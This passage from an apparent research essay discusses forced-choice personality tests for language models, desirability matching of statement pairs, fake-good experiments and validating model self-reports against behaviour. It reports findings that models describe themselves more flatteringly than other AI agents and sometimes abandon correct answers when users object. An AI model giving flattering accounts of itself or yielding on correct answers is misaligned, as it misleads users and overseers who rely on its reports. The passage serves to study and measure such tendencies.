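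| Close matching, more mixed blocks | 6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | .91 |
| Loose matching | 13 | 0.86 | 0.38 | .94 |
| Loosest matching | 12 | 1.09 | 0.70 | .94 |
| Likert | – | – | 0.47 | – |

Inflation is in standard deviations, and the inflation figures and correlations are both corrected for unreliable scores. The most loosely matched test was easier to fake than the Likert version, so forced choice alone does not prevent faking. Putting a flattering statement beside an unflattering one may make the better answer more obvious.

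The most closely matched test was the hardest to fake, but it was the worst at measuring personality. The correlations between its traits barely resembled those from the Likert version, with a similarity of .17 on an index where the other three tests scored .64 to .71. It also explained only 11.7% of the variance in outcomes on average, compared with 16.7% for the most loosely matched test and 18.1% for Likert items. Some of the Likert advantage is probably because many of the outcomes were also rating scales. For facts such as education and wages, Likert items explained 8.5% of the variance and the most closely matched test 7.2%, while the test with 13 mixed blocks did best at 9.9%.

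Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend that up to about 30% of the blocks be mixed and the rest closely matched. Okada and colleagues' pairs are mixed only in a formal sense and match very closely, so their test is more like the most closely matched human test, which also had a small faking shift and weaker measurement.

The 30% figure may not carry over to language models. A mixed pair is informative only if the respondent treats a statement and its opposite as opposites, and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that every model it tested distinguished between the two kinds of wording less sharply than people do. The Likert results from Li, Shi and colleagues also suggest this problem. GPT-4o's trait scores from positive and reversed statements, which should be close, differed by an average of 1.9 points on a seven-point scale. A test builder should check how models answer opposite statements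 before relying on mixed pairs.

### When the two formats agree

Bäckström and Björklund started their simulations, in which the two formats converged, from people's real Likert answers. They grouped statements into blocks of three and assumed that each respondent would choose the statement they had rated highest. With 20 mixed blocks, the trait scores correlated with the original Likert scores at .73 to .84. With 1,000 blocks, far more than any real test could use, the correlations reached .97 or .98.

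The simulated respondents' choices came from their ratings, so they could not behave differently in the two formats, and any flattery in the ratings carried over to the choices. Bäckström and Björklund also combined statements at random, without matching them for desirability, so their result is weaker evidence about closely matched pairs. In the real human data that Speer and colleagues analysed, the two formats correlated at .73 when people answered both honestly, and at .59 when they faked the forced-choice version.

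There is some evidence that the formats agree when models play characters. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either choose one of three ways to handle their emotions or rate all three. Every significant correlation between a character's traits and its preferred strategies had the same direction in both formats. The characters were not told to make a good impression, and the formats would be most likely to differ under that instruction.

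Bäckström and Björklund's solution is to reword statements until they are neither flattering nor unflattering, which would reduce the bias in both formats. For an AI respondent, this would still require ratings of how desirable each statement is for an AI.

### Why a small shift does not prove honesty

A fake-good experiment measures the difference between two sets of answers, and both sets can be wrong. Suppose two models each have a true conscientiousness score of 0.

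| Model | True score | Score under the honest instruction | Score under the fake-good instruction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Model A appears to resist faking only because its honest answers are already inflated. Model B's honest answers are nearly correct, even though its answers shift far more when it fakes.

There is evidence that models answer like model A. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often 12 model versions misbehaved in various situations and asked the models to predict those rates. Without being told to make a good impression, the models predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general".

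A small shift can also mean that the test is insensitive, since a model that chose at random would show no shift. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which models' survey answers became close to random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. Matching causes a milder version of this problem in human scores. In *It's All Relative* (2026), Chawota, Speer and colleagues compared the two formats in 49 samples and found that balancing desirability within blocks made trait scores depend more on one another. More interdependent scores were harder to inflate, but were also poorer measures of the traits.

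Okada and colleagues could partly rule out that the test was insensitive because they had assigned each character's traits and could check whether the scores recovered them. A model answering as itself has no assigned profile, so researchers need other ways to check the desirability values and the scores.

### Telling a model to look good as an AI

The most direct check is to repeat the fake-good experiment with the model as the respondent. The researcher tells it to answer honestly in one condition and to make the best possible impression as an AI assistant in the other. If the statements in a pair are equally desirable by the model's own standard, the second instruction should not consistently lead it to choose one over the other.

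The researcher should examine each pair separately, because opposite errors can cancel in a trait score. In the invented example of planning and imagination, a gap of 2.2 points reduced the probability of choosing imagination from 50% to 31%. With 100 answers under each instruction, the 95% margin on that change is about 13 percentage points, so the mismatch would be visible. A gap of half a point would change the probability by only about 4 points, and reducing the margin to that size would take roughly 1,000 answers under each instruction. The prompts should vary in wording and in which statement comes first.

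The test also needs a few deliberately mismatched pairs. If the model's choices do not change even on those, the instruction had no effect, and stable answers to the matched pairs are not evidence that the matching works.

This check can find pairs that are unequal by the model's standard, but not pairs that only people would consider unequal. It can also miss a mismatch if the model already favours the more flattering statement under the honest instruction, as model A would. Adding an instruction to make the *worst* possible impression helps, because the model should then move towards the less flattering statement.

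### Matching on a second group's ratings

Another check is to collect AI-target ratings from a different group, build new pairs from those ratings, and give both tests to the same models. For example, one test could use ratings from people who use chatbots every week, and the other could use ratings from the general public. If a model's openness score is high on one test and low on the other, the score may depend on which group supplied the ratings.

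The scores could also differ because the new test puts different statements together. The four human tests that Li, Zhang and colleagues built from one set of statements gave quite different results. To measure this effect, the researcher can split one group of raters at random, build a test from each half, and compare the scores. Scores from the two groups' tests would have to differ by more than the scores from the two halves do to suggest that the groups' standards matter.

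A version that takes less work is to keep the original pairs, calculate the desirability gap within each pair from the second group's ratings, and rescore the test without the pairs that no longer match. This avoids new combinations of statements but leaves fewer pairs to score.

Neither version can detect a mistake that both groups make. If users and the public both misread "I state things plainly without qualifying language", the two tests will give the same wrong result.

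### Comparing scores with behaviour

Comparing the scores with the model's behaviour is the only one of these checks that can show whether the scores describe the model. A researcher could test whether models with high conscientiousness scores make fewer careless errors on long tasks.

The evidence suggests that this will be difficult. In Contreras's study, models' self-descriptions hardly matched human ratings of their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of only .04 when they asked models directly how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. The correlation rose to .22 when the models instead chose which of two situations would produce the behaviour more often. This modestly favours comparative questions, although the choices were between situations, and the researchers had not matched these for desirability.

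Even a positive correlation may not show that a model knows anything specific to itself. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at .24, and their predictions about AI agents in general did just as well, at .28. A validation study should therefore include the same questions about a typical AI assistant and check whether a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour any better.

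The number of models is another limit. With 25 models, a correlation of .30 has a 95% interval from about −.11 to .62, and the interval would exclude zero only with more than 40 models. Blandfort and Pawar partly avoided this problem by comparing many situations within each model.

A comparison could fail even if the desirability values were right, because the model may describe itself badly, the trait may not exist in language models, or the chosen task may not measure it. To test the values themselves, a researcher could build two tests of equal length from the same pool of items, one matched on person-target ratings and the other on AI-target ratings. If the AI-target version consistently predicted behaviour better across several random assemblies of each test, the new values would be the most likely reason.
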